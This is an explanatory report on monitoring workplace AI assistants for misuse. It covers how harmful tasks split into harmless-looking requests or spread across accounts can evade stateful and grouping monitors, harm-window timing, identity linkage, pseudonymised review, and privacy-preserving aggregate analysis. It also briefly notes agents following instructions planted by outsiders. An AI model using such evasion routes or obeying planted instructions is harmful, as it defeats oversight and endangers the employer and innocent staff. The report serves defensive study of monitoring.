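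## Can a harmful task be recognised when it is split into harmless requests?

Task splitting, which research papers call decomposition, means dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. A stateful monitor, which uses evidence from earlier requests to judge new ones, can recognise some split tasks. But the related requests must be linked to one another, and even then the monitor often raises an alert at the wrong time.

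Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define task splitting formally. A person with a harmful goal *h* makes the requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, such that

*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*

The symbol ⊨ here means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together are enough to accomplish the goal, but no single request is. The log will look much the same whether an employee plans the split in advance or asks each question as it comes up.

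### A payments clerk's questions

Suppose a payments clerk asks the work assistant three questions over two weeks: how large a payment can be before it needs a second approval, which form changes a supplier's bank details, and how the company's cleaning contractor usually words its invoices. She may be new to the job, writing a guide for whoever covers her holiday, or planning to have a false invoice paid into her own account.

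| Question | Routine reason for asking | Record that would give it a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What is the limit for a single approval? | She handles payments every day | Several invoices just under the limit, all entered by her |
| Which form changes a supplier's bank details? | A supplier has moved to another bank | A change that the supplier never requested, or a new account number that matches an employee's in the payroll system |
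| How does the contractor word its invoices? | She has to match invoices to orders | An invoice with no purchase order, for work nobody can confirm |

Business records could also clear her, for example a letter from the supplier about its new bank or an email from her manager asking for the holiday guide.

None of these records is part of her conversations with the assistant, so even a perfect analysis of her prompts would not show whether the supplier had asked for the change. But the matching account number would justify an investigation even if she had never used the assistant.

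### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest type is a single-request monitor, which scores how suspicious each prompt or agent action is without considering earlier ones. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor blocks the request or alerts someone. The clerk's questions would all score low, and they should, because thousands of honest clerks ask them.

A conversation monitor scores the whole exchange again each time somebody adds a message, so it assesses the requests together. If the clerk asked all three questions in one chat, the third might raise the score. But people normally ask such questions in separate chats on separate days, and the monitor would then score each one without the earlier ones.

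One remedy is for the monitor to remember each user's earlier prompts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and shows them to a language model whenever the user sends a new one. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With the larger of two models, AUC rose from 0.71 when prompts were judged singly to 0.86 when users were judged by their stored prompts. With the smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms were still a serious problem when most of a harmful user's prompts were harmless, as they normally would be for an employee who also uses the tool for work.

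A grouping monitor goes further and connects requests from different sessions and accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that works in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the new request, with its surrounding conversation, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Software turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
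3. The software compares the embedding with the centre of each existing group. The request joins the nearest group, or starts a new one if no group is close enough.
4. The group stores the request and its score, leaving out duplicates.
5. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the request next to the group's most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

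Several mildly suspicious requests can together trigger a closer review that none would have triggered alone. Most requests never reached the last step, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

The third step would group the clerk's questions about approval limits and supplier forms with those of everyone else in the payments department. The groups would be accurate, since these people do ask about the same things, but they would do little to help identify who was planning a fraud.

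### How much grouping helps

Brown and colleagues tested their monitor on hacking tasks that AI agents had split between accounts. They hid the harmful conversations among harmless ones about programming and web use, with 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one in one test and 100 in another. They counted a campaign, meaning all the requests that serve one harmful task, as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

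| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, more sensitive setting | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times, more sensitive setting | Grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |

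The grouping monitor did better in every comparison. In the last pair of rows, it caught the same share of campaigns while interrupting fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

The grouping monitor also caught campaigns earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, Brown and colleagues report that its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor, a reduction of about 30%. Part of that gain comes from missing fewer campaigns, because a missed campaign counts at its full length. In this comparison, the grouping monitor caught 85% of campaigns and the ordinary monitor caught 68%.

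According to the paper, the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show the narrowing directly, since the gap in campaigns caught is 6 to 12 percentage points in the smaller stream and about 11 in the larger one, at different false-alarm rates. It does show that the task gets harder: the grouping monitor caught 81–87% of campaigns in the smaller stream while interrupting 2–3% of harmless conversations, but had to interrupt 4.3% to catch 85% in the larger one. This is probably because more harmless work ends up in each group and dilutes the evidence.

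In the larger stream, about one conversation in a hundred was part of an attack. The share in a company's traffic would be even smaller. If employees started 20,000 harmless conversations a day, about 290 of them would be interrupted at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table.

Requests that form a hacking task may also be easier to group than those that form office fraud. Brown and colleagues say their method helps when the pieces of a task leave enough related evidence, and pieces of a hacking task tend to share technical details. A question about an approval limit and one about a contractor's invoice have little in common except that both concern payments. However, both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a current model might detect connections that it missed.

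Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor while able to see all its scores. One weakness was that ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory for too long and caused many false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries. As the monitor linked more related activity across sessions, it flagged harmful requests more often. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first but stopped rising after several thousand words.

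### The harm window

Most tests count a split task as caught if the monitor flags any part of it. Pramod and colleagues argue that timing matters too, because a company can't recall data once someone has sent it away. They define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the goal.

If the payments clerk were using an agent, the window might open when the agent drafted an invoice for work nobody had done, and close when it submitted the payment. Flagging her question about approval limits would be too early, because nobody had done anything wrong at that point. If the flag came a week after the payment, the company could no longer stop it, though it might still get its money back.

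To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues assembled about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working for a user. The transcripts include 582 harmful tasks that users had split into three to 13 requests, 583 harmless tasks split in the same way, and copies of the harmful ones with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. Others show the agent refusing, or following instructions that an outsider had planted in material it read. The team ran 17 monitor configurations on the transcripts and allowed each to flag up to 10% of the harmless ones.

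The table gives the results on split tasks for four configurations that used the same language model, Gemma 4.

| What the monitor sees and judges | AUC | Harmful tasks flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation; all requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation; agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
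| Extracts from the conversation, chosen by a first model and scored by a second | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor that judged all the requests together scored best of the four on the usual measures, AUC and the share of tasks flagged, but it was the worst at timing. Both measures give full credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript, so a monitor that rates requests as suspicious from the start does well on them.

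Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. When Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them, most concerned preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves, and one came before the transcript contained anything harmful. Some were only slightly early, because the monitor that judged all the requests together often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful act. Allowing for this brought its timing close to that of the monitor that judged actions. A grace period of four messages raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points across the five configurations tested.

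On a public chatbot, an early flag may mean that a stranger gets a refusal and moves on. At work, it may lead an investigator to open a file on a named colleague who has so far only asked how approvals work. A conversation at that point might prevent a fraud if she was planning one. But if she was writing a holiday guide, the company has put an honest employee under suspicion, with no harmful act to test that suspicion against.

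Monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts on most models when the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. An employer might reasonably disagree, since the employee still asked for something harmful, such as a forged invoice. But the alert should then state that the employee made the request and the agent refused it.

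Judging the agent's actions also made it easier to recognise instructions planted by an outsider. The monitor that judged all the requests together had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while the one that saw the same conversation but judged the agent's latest action scored 0.99. A company that monitored only employees' requests could miss an attack on an innocent employee's assistant, and any stolen data would appear to have left through that employee's account.

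These figures probably overstate how well the monitors perform. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring, and setting them in advance lowered Gemma's share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated every tool. Language models also marked where the harm in the split tasks began, and when two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only about two-thirds of the time.

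The monitor given only the agent's latest message still flagged 78% of the split tasks, presumably because many of them ended in something plainly harmful, such as mailing out stolen passwords. This is another reason to expect worse results in an accounts department, where a fraudulent payment may look exactly like the honest ones before it.

### Why identity linkage matters

Identity linkage means knowing that several requests, sessions or accounts belong to the same person. Its value is easiest to see in a calculation that combines weak signs, none of which would prove anything alone.

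Suppose one employee in about 2,000 is misusing the assistant, so the odds that any particular employee is a misuser are 1 to 2,000. A sign might be a question about approval limits from someone who has never asked before, or a supplier form opened without a matching request. If a sign is twice as likely to appear when there is misuse as when there is not, seeing it doubles the odds. When the signs are independent, the doublings multiply:

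odds after *n* signs = (1 / 2,000) × 2ⁿ

The probability of misuse is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Signs visible | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Five | 32 to 2,000 | 1.6% |
| Ten | 1,024 to 2,000 | 34% |

Ten signs in one record raise the probability to about 34%, which is enough to justify a careful look but far from enough for an accusation. If the person splits the same activity equally between two accounts that the monitor can't connect, each account shows five signs and the probability for each is under 2%. Neither account would stand out much in a company where many honest people also show a few signs.

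This works only if the signs are independent, and often they are not. A clerk writing a holiday guide will ask about limits, forms and invoices because of that one task. If her ten signs come in five pairs, and the second sign in each pair always follows from the first, they provide only as much evidence as five independent signs. The true probability is then 1.6%, but a monitor that multiplied all ten would report 34%.

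Linking the wrong requests causes a similar error. If two honest clerks share a login and each shows five warning signs, the monitor will attribute all ten to one person.

In experiments by Brown and colleagues, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every harmful task that was split into requests within one conversation, but far fewer of those split across several accounts.

Software can partly make up for not knowing who sent each request by relying on the content of the requests. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to group requests that serve the same harmful aim, without information about their senders. It recognised more than 76% of the harmful aims in a large test collection and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The system had about 8,600 examples of harmful aims, taken from collections that researchers use to test whether chatbots refuse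 dangerous requests. A company that wanted to detect invoice fraud this way would struggle to find even a hundred documented examples of staff using an assistant for it.

However, examining the content of requests is a limited substitute for linking them to the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service that cannot link a determined person's identities cannot reliably stop split tasks without also refusing too many honest users' requests. They name reliably linking identities as one remedy, though it would somewhat reduce access and privacy.

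### Linkage inside a company

Employers can link one person's requests more easily than public chatbot providers can. A workplace identity system usually gives each employee one account, and the assistant's log records that account with every request, so the employer doesn't have to guess from the wording whether requests made days apart came from the same person. With a public chatbot, anyone can open several accounts, and the provider may have no dependable way to connect them.

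The same sign-in often covers email, file storage and the payments system, so the employer can connect what an employee asked the AI tool with what happened next. Microsoft's insider-risk software applies a workplace version of this idea. It sorts a user's actions into collection, exfiltration (taking data out), obfuscation and clean-up, and looks for sequences of them. Someone who downloads files, gives them less sensitive-looking names and saves them to a portable device will trigger one alert for the whole sequence, which has fewer ordinary explanations than any one of those steps.

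The evidence may also be spread thinly over time. In Flynt's simulated company, only 106 of the 2,904 records that the models had to examine came from misconduct. One employee copied files, compressed them and moved them out on successive days, so a monitor that examined one day at a time would never capture the whole sequence. But a rule that required two kinds of evidence before escalating a case would always have missed the leak by another employee, who carelessly left passwords in descriptions of code changes and did nothing else wrong. A monitor should therefore wait for more evidence in a case like the clerk's questions, but respond immediately to an exposed password even if it is the only sign.

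Work sign-in does not connect everything a person does, most obviously what they do on personal accounts. In the OpenAI case, according to Gioino, the alleged trail was split between the company's own agent and a chatbot account linked to the suspect's wife.

Detection can also fail when a task is split between colleagues. Two clerks may work together, or one may ask the other an innocent-sounding question, so that part of the evidence is recorded under the name of someone who knows nothing about the task. In Flynt's simulation, a model could explain the misuse of Chris's account only if it also examined Jax's phone call. Linking colleagues' activity in this way brings more innocent people into an investigation, and some models that detected the attack still misclassified Chris, who was its victim.

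Some of the evidence may never reach a computer. A clerk who has worked in payments for ten years knows the approval limit and has seen hundreds of the contractor's invoices, so she has no reason to ask the assistant about either. A monitor that looks for revealing questions will therefore detect more signs from new employees, who have to ask, than from experienced ones, who may be in a better position to commit fraud.

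Shared agents also make it harder to link requests to the person who made them, because the payments system may record only the agent's name. The company can restore the link by making the agent pass on the identity of whoever requested each action. That would also protect honest colleagues from suspicion over requests they never made.

### The cost of a longer memory

Each improvement in detection described above requires the employer to keep more information or connect more of it.

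| Monitor | What it has to keep | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | Nothing after the check | Nothing |
| Conversation | The current chat | One person's requests in one chat |
| Memory for each person | The person's most suspicious prompts | One person's requests in all chats |
| Grouping | Embeddings or group summaries, and the text of suspicious requests | Requests from many people |
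| Monitor joined to business records | Any of the above, with payments, email or personnel data | A person's conversations with the rest of their working life |

Pramod and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that a monitor "is a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A single-request monitor is a fairly mild form of surveillance because it can discard each prompt immediately. The monitor in the last row comes close to pervasive surveillance if it runs continuously on everyone's content with their names attached.

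If 5,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day, a monitor that keeps every prompt for 60 working days holds six million. If five of those employees are misusing the assistant, almost all of the stored prompts come from other people.

Storing embeddings instead of text reduces what a curious reader can see, but it does not make the data harmless. Embeddings place similar texts close together, so a monitor that can group questions about supplier payments could also group everyone who had asked about redundancy pay, pregnancy leave or joining a union. If the groups were linked to names, a manager could identify those people without reading any of their conversations.

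The names can be hidden at first. Microsoft's insider-risk software replaces each one with a code by default. The code still links ten signs to one person, and an analyst can examine them without learning whose they are. This protects people from casual curiosity, but the employer collects just as much data, and a payments clerk in a small office may be recognisable from her work alone.

A longer memory can also weaken the evidence. Suppose an honest clerk shows one of the signs each month in her normal work. A monitor with a one-month memory will record one sign, but one with a ten-month memory will record ten. If it still doubles the odds of misuse for each sign, it will put the probability that she is misusing the tool at 34%. This is an error because a sign that is twice as likely under misuse in any one month is not twice as likely over ten months, when most honest clerks will have shown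 it too. An employer that lengthens the memory therefore has to remeasure how common each sign is among innocent people over the longer period. Otherwise, long-serving employees will gradually come under suspicion because of old questions.

Deleting old evidence has drawbacks too. A monitor that deletes its evidence after 30 days would miss a clerk who asked about invoices in January and entered a false one in April, and it would never link the sales representative's two contracts a day as parts of a collection of 40.

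For some kinds of misuse, the employer can avoid much of this trade-off by starting from the business record. The payments system could compare every new supplier account number with those in payroll, without storing anyone's conversations in the monitor. A match would give the company a specific reason to look at the clerk's recent questions and nobody else's. This check would miss a fraud that used a friend's bank account, and it would not warn the company while the clerk was only asking questions. But if it ran before the payment was sent, it would flag the fraud inside the harm window, where most of the conversation monitors failed to place their first flag.

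## How can AI logs be searched without exposing everyone's conversations?

Few searches start with a lead as strong as a supplier's new account number that matches an employee's. With a weaker lead, a company can still search in stages, checking less revealing evidence first and reading a conversation only if that evidence points to it. If the company only wants to know how staff generally use the assistant, it can analyse conversations in bulk without showing anyone individual ones.

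### A search in four stages

Suppose an AI assistant opens 40 contracts for a sales representative in one afternoon, and an hour later she sends a file to a private email address. Software can connect the two events using only metadata. It lists her under a code, such as Employee 4821, so nobody needs to know her name yet.

The two events together justify an automatic check of content. Software scans Employee 4821's prompts and answers from that afternoon for customers' prices. It records which rule matched and discards the text it scanned. If the answers contained prices for all 40 customers, an analyst reads those conversations, seeing the employee's code but not her name. The analyst might find that she was preparing a price review, and close the case without learning who she is. Otherwise, the analyst submits a written reason and asks for permission to unmask her, which means reversing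 the code to reveal her name.

| Stage | Who sees what | What justifies the next step | How long the search keeps its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata search | Software sees activity under codes, and analysts see only alerts | Signs that fit together, such as many contracts opened and a file sent to a private address | 12 months |
| Automatic content check | Software reads one account's text for a set period, and analysts see which rule matched | A match that bears on the original concern | No text; the flag for 90 days |
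| Pseudonymised review | One analyst reads the matching conversations under a code | A written account of why ordinary work doesn't explain them | 30 days, unless a case follows |
| Unmasking | A named investigator sees the employee's identity and the evidence | The employee's answer, before any decision about discipline | Until the case and any appeal end |

These periods are examples, and the law may require different ones. Twelve months of metadata would cover the typical fraud in the examiners' survey, but the text should be kept for less time because it reveals more. These limits apply to the copies made for the search, not to the assistant's own chat history. Where the product allows it, the company can place a hold on one account's chats once the metadata justifies it, instead of archiving everyone's.

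In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 employees, a detector flagged about 104 people and an independent second check narrowed them to about nine. If the content check worked as well as that second check, software would scan the conversations of the 104 and an analyst would read those of the nine. Neither would examine the conversations of the other 9,896 employees.

Because the metadata check comes first, misuse that leaves no sign in the metadata, such as faking a receipt, never reaches the content check. To catch fake receipts, the company would have to scan everyone's prompts or check receipts when employees submit them.

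### Microsoft's pseudonyms

Before a company monitors anyone individually, it can use Microsoft's insider-risk software to run a scan that Microsoft says returns only combined results without usernames. Microsoft's *MC947048* (2024), a notice to administrators about risky use of AI, suggests starting with this company-wide scan and then creating a policy. Analysts can see a prompt and its answer together in the policy's alerts, along with any sensitive data they contain.

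Microsoft's default codes replace employees' names, so Grace Taylor appears as AnonIS8-988 in the company's example. According to Microsoft's privacy guide, the alerts also hide job title, department and location, and the software looks only for types of activity that an administrator has switched on.

A company can also divide the work between roles. Microsoft lets analysts and investigators examine alerts, but only investigators can open Content Explorer and see the files involved. Auditors can read the log of what everyone else did but can't access the alerts.

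In May 2026, Microsoft began letting analysts read the prompts and answers behind an alert while the employee's name stays hidden. According to Microsoft's *MC1304292* (2026), an authorized analyst must take a separate step to reveal the name. heise online's *Microsoft Purview*, a German news report, described the promise to show more while preserving privacy as "reminiscent of a square circle". The criticism is partly fair, since a conversation can easily identify the person who wrote it. But it is better for analysts to read the text before learning the name, because they can then clear someone without knowing who it was. A bigger problem is that Microsoft turned the feature on by default, so a company that had told its staff that analysts saw only alerts could have broken that promise without changing a setting.

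The codes also have several gaps:

- Names still appear in the details of some activities and in the files themselves.
- Alerts exported through Microsoft's programming interface or to its legal-search tool show usernames, though exports to a spreadsheet format keep the codes.
- The dashboard of the Triage Agent, an AI tool that ranks alerts, shows names even when the rest of the software hides them.
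- Switching the codes off reveals everyone with a current or past alert, so it is far too broad a way to identify one suspect.

#### How work reveals the person

An analyst may recognise an employee from the work alone. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and an alert concerns German sales contracts, which 60 of them handle. If the activity took place on a Sunday, perhaps six of those 60 were working. If the employee also asked for a summary in Portuguese, only one may be left. None of these facts identifies the employee by itself, but the analyst might need all three to judge the case.

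Files can be just as revealing. A draft appraisal names its subject, and a document's history may name its author. An employee might mention in a prompt that her maternity leave starts in May. A colleague who reads her emails every day might also recognise her by a favourite phrase, a repeated spelling mistake or the way she gives instructions.

A company can reduce this risk by giving the case to an analyst in another office and showing only the relevant passages, with names and personal details removed. It can't remove everything, because the name of a stolen file may be the main evidence. Microsoft lets companies restrict investigators to one region, such as Germany. That reduces the number of employees each investigator can look into, but makes the investigator more likely to know the suspect. According to Microsoft's table of permissions, the regional limit doesn't apply to Content Explorer.

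### Summaries of many conversations

If the company has no suspect and wants to understand general patterns, it can use aggregate analysis, which describes groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described an early large-scale system of this kind, which Anthropic built for its public chatbot. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
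2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and puts similar ones into groups, called clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

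The minimum number of accounts prevents one busy employee from filling a cluster alone. When Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94% under the right broad topic. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so few employers would find the method too expensive.

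Anthropic also used Clio to enforce its rules. For those searches, it dropped the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small group of authorized staff could trace results back to accounts. These staff found a network of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. An employer could switch between the two kinds of search just as easily, so a promise that managers will see only trends depends on who can change the settings.

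#### Mistakes and small groups

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations, none from Team or Enterprise customers. The researchers wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation. Anthropic (2026) reports that badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

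Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. An employer looking for misuse could easily make this mistake by asking what was suspicious about each conversation, and would get a long list of suspicions about ordinary work. The employer should allow the answer "nothing notable" and test the question first on conversations that staff have agreed to share.

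Small groups create another difficulty, because readers can sometimes work out a hidden number from the published ones. In Anthropic's example, the published figures for a cluster of 100 conversations show 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration. The one remaining conversation must have involved high frustration, even though the system hid that category. In an office, colleagues may be able to guess whose it was. Raising the minimum group size helps, but a minimum of 50 accounts would hide everything about a department of 12.

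Anthropic asked a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's results. The lab could not identify anyone in two weeks, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

#### Leakage from summaries

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found that several layers of protection can fail together. They tested their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations. An attacker who added conversations to the data could make the published summaries reveal another person's medical history, in well over half of cases under the conditions most favorable to the attack. The automated privacy checks missed major leaks.

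Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and any planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a huge amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to a study may know its design in advance, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

Both of Anthropic's obstacles would be smaller inside a company. Employees all use the same assistant, there is far less traffic, and the employer may analyse every conversation instead of a sample. Because colleagues know more about one another than strangers do, an employer should treat summaries of this kind as confidential and show them only to the few people who need them.

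### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. The analysis has to include some randomness, so that any result could have come from slightly different data. For every person and every possible set of results,

P(result, with her real data) ≤ e^ε × P(result, with her data replaced)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and the company chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε were zero, the results would not depend on her data.

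A simple way to achieve this is to add random noise to a count. Suppose 12 employees have received an answer containing payroll data, and the company wants to publish that count. Changing one person's data can move it by at most one, to 11 or 13. The company adds noise from a Laplace distribution, in which an error of size *x* has a probability proportional to e^(−ε|*x*|). The errors needed to reach any given published number from 12 and from 13 differ in size by at most one, so the probabilities of publishing that number differ by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the typical error is about one. That hardly matters in a count of 600, but it could hide the difference between one employee and none.

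#### Private summaries

Summaries are harder to protect because they contain words as well as numbers. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) protects them by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the final text. The system adds noise when it places the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then picks up to five keywords from a set list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. In a separate prompt, a model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model obeying an instruction to leave out private details.

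Liu and colleagues tested the system on public chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics in unprotected summaries also appeared in the private ones. The total ε in the table is the sum of the amounts they assigned to each step, including creating the keyword list.

| Protection | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
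| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

At the highest level of protection, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The guarantee was still loose, because it allowed one conversation to change the odds of a given result by a factor of up to roughly 148 (e⁵), though the real effect may be far smaller. A language model preferred the private summaries to the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons, but it gave both kinds very low marks.

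Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but an employee may have hundreds. Each extra conversation can multiply the limit again, so two conversations with an ε of 1 each allow a factor of e², or about 7.4. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system that protects all of a user's records together by capping how much each person can contribute to the totals. The system measures topics chosen in advance and adds noise to the totals. A language model then writes a report from those totals, and a program checks the report's claims against them.

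An employer might list topics such as "cannot open a shared file" or "asks for customer prices". The per-user cap would stop one heavy user from dominating the results, but the results would miss any form of misuse that nobody had thought to list. Razeghi tested this user-level protection on shop and restaurant reviews, which are much simpler than conversations with an assistant that works across a company's files.

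### Why an aggregate cannot name one misuser

Suppose an investigator flags employees using only a differentially private report. Consider one misuser, and imagine replacing her records with those of an innocent person. The chance that the investigator would flag her then is the false-positive rate. Since her real data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε,

chance of flagging the misuser ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

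With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance is at most 2.7%. This limit holds however the investigator analyses the report, provided the investigator has no other information about her conduct.

| ε | Highest chance of flagging a misuser, at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 5 | No useful limit |

In the company with 10,000 employees and five misusers, an ε of 1 would let the investigator catch at most 0.14 misusers a month on average, while flagging about 100 innocent people. A better model can't raise this limit, because a report that reliably exposed one guilty person would have to depend heavily on that person's data, which the guarantee rules out for everyone, guilty or innocent.

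The calculation uses a definition based on replacing one person's data. Some systems, including Urania, use one based on adding or removing a single record. Replacing a record takes both steps, so the factor becomes e^(2ε). With ε = 1, the highest chance would then be 7.4% instead of 2.7%, even if each person had only one record.

At an ε of 5, the formula no longer rules out finding a misuser, but the report could still miss one because Urania drops small clusters and publishes only common keywords. Clio has no such formula, but its minimum group sizes have a similar effect. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

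Aggregates are more useful for problems that many people share. If 60 employees in unrelated departments receive answers containing payroll data, somebody has probably given the whole company access to a payroll folder. The company can correct the permissions without finding out who asked. If network records for a whole support team show that customers' complaints keep being pasted into personal AI accounts, the team may need a better company-approved tool.

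Aggregates can also show where a detector is unfair. Tamkin and colleagues grouped conversations that Anthropic's safety software had flagged and found clusters of harmless ones, including requests for help with CVs and programming questions that touched on security. An employer could group its own false alarms in the same way. If many came from translators or night workers, it could change the detector without reopening each person's conversations.

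### Protecting only the innocent

Differential privacy normally protects everyone equally. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) proposes a version that protects innocent people but lets investigators identify the guilty. Its main example is a search for terrorists through records of who contacts whom.

The method divides people into a protected group and a targeted group. Investigators don't know which group someone belongs to until they investigate that person, and they can carry out only a limited number of investigations. They start with one known target and investigate that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets, until they find no more targets this way. To find a separate group of targets, they score everyone else on closeness to the targets already found, such as by the number of shared contacts. They add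 random noise to the scores and investigate people in order of the noisy scores.

The only output is a list of confirmed targets. The guarantee is that changing all of one innocent person's contacts would change the probability of any such list by a limited factor. If the search finds *k* separate groups, that factor is at most

e^((*k* − 1)ε)

The search needs no noise while it follows contacts within a group, because it eventually examines all of them and lists the same targets regardless of the order. It needs noise only when it moves to a new group, because an innocent person may link the two groups.

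Kearns and colleagues tested the method on a network of 235,710 film actors that linked those who had appeared in the same film. They used a random process to choose which actors were targets. With ε = 1/20, the private search found nearly as many targets as an ordinary one when most targets belonged to one large group. The private search fell further behind when the targets formed several medium-sized groups. The limit on the risk to innocent people stayed below a factor of two.

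#### Would it work in an office?

The method fits some cases of collusion. If a company has proof that one clerk approved false invoices, it could examine the colleagues who approved payments with her. Outsiders who later learned which employees were dismissed could infer little about an innocent colleague's contacts, such as whether he often wrote to a union representative.

The search works much less well for an employee acting alone. It needs a known misuser to start from, and a lone misuser may have no link to any other. Each lone misuser also counts as a separate group, so the guarantee weakens with each one found. With ε = 1/20, finding five gives a factor of about 1.2, and finding 20 gives about 2.6. The noise behind these limits has a typical size of 20, which would obscure the scores in an office where two colleagues share 15 contacts.

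Kearns and colleagues also assume that investigations always give the right answer and that nobody notices them. Workplace investigators can get it wrong, and the guarantee does not protect an innocent person whom the company wrongly puts on the list of confirmed targets. Others will also notice an investigation once the investigator has to question the employee's manager.

Another difficulty is that the method treats guilt as a fixed fact, separate from the private data. But an employee is a misuser because of what she did with the assistant, and the evidence is in the records the company wants to protect. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee could extend to such cases.

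Even where the method works, it limits only what others learn from the results, and investigators can still examine any number of people. A search that investigated every employee and named only the guilty would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, because the result would not depend on anyone's contacts. Most employees would call that pervasive surveillance. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this gap and treat the examination itself as a separate loss of privacy, which they call "intrusion". An employer can still borrow their fixed limit on the number of investigations and their rule that only confirmed cases leave the investigating team.

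### Safeguards on investigators

Investigators are authorized users too, and they can misuse their access by looking up a former partner or helping a manager identify a critic. The stages of a search protect employees only if investigators can't skip them.

One person should request the unmasking of a user's name and another should decide, preferably someone outside both the security team and the suspect's department. Microsoft's software lets a company separate these roles for forensic captures, which record activity on an employee's device, so that one role requests a capture and another approves it. But it also provides a combined role whose members can request, approve and view captures and export the audit log. A company that gives everyone this role for convenience has no real separation. For revealing a name, the May 2026 notice mentions only an authorized analyst, so the company may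 have to add the second approval itself.

Approval can also become a formality. If an approver has accepted all of the last 100 requests, the investigators may be exceptionally careful, but it may also be that nobody is checking. Each request should state the suspected misuse, the evidence, the period to search and why a less intrusive step would not be enough. The approver should be able to grant part of a request, such as one week of conversations instead of six months.

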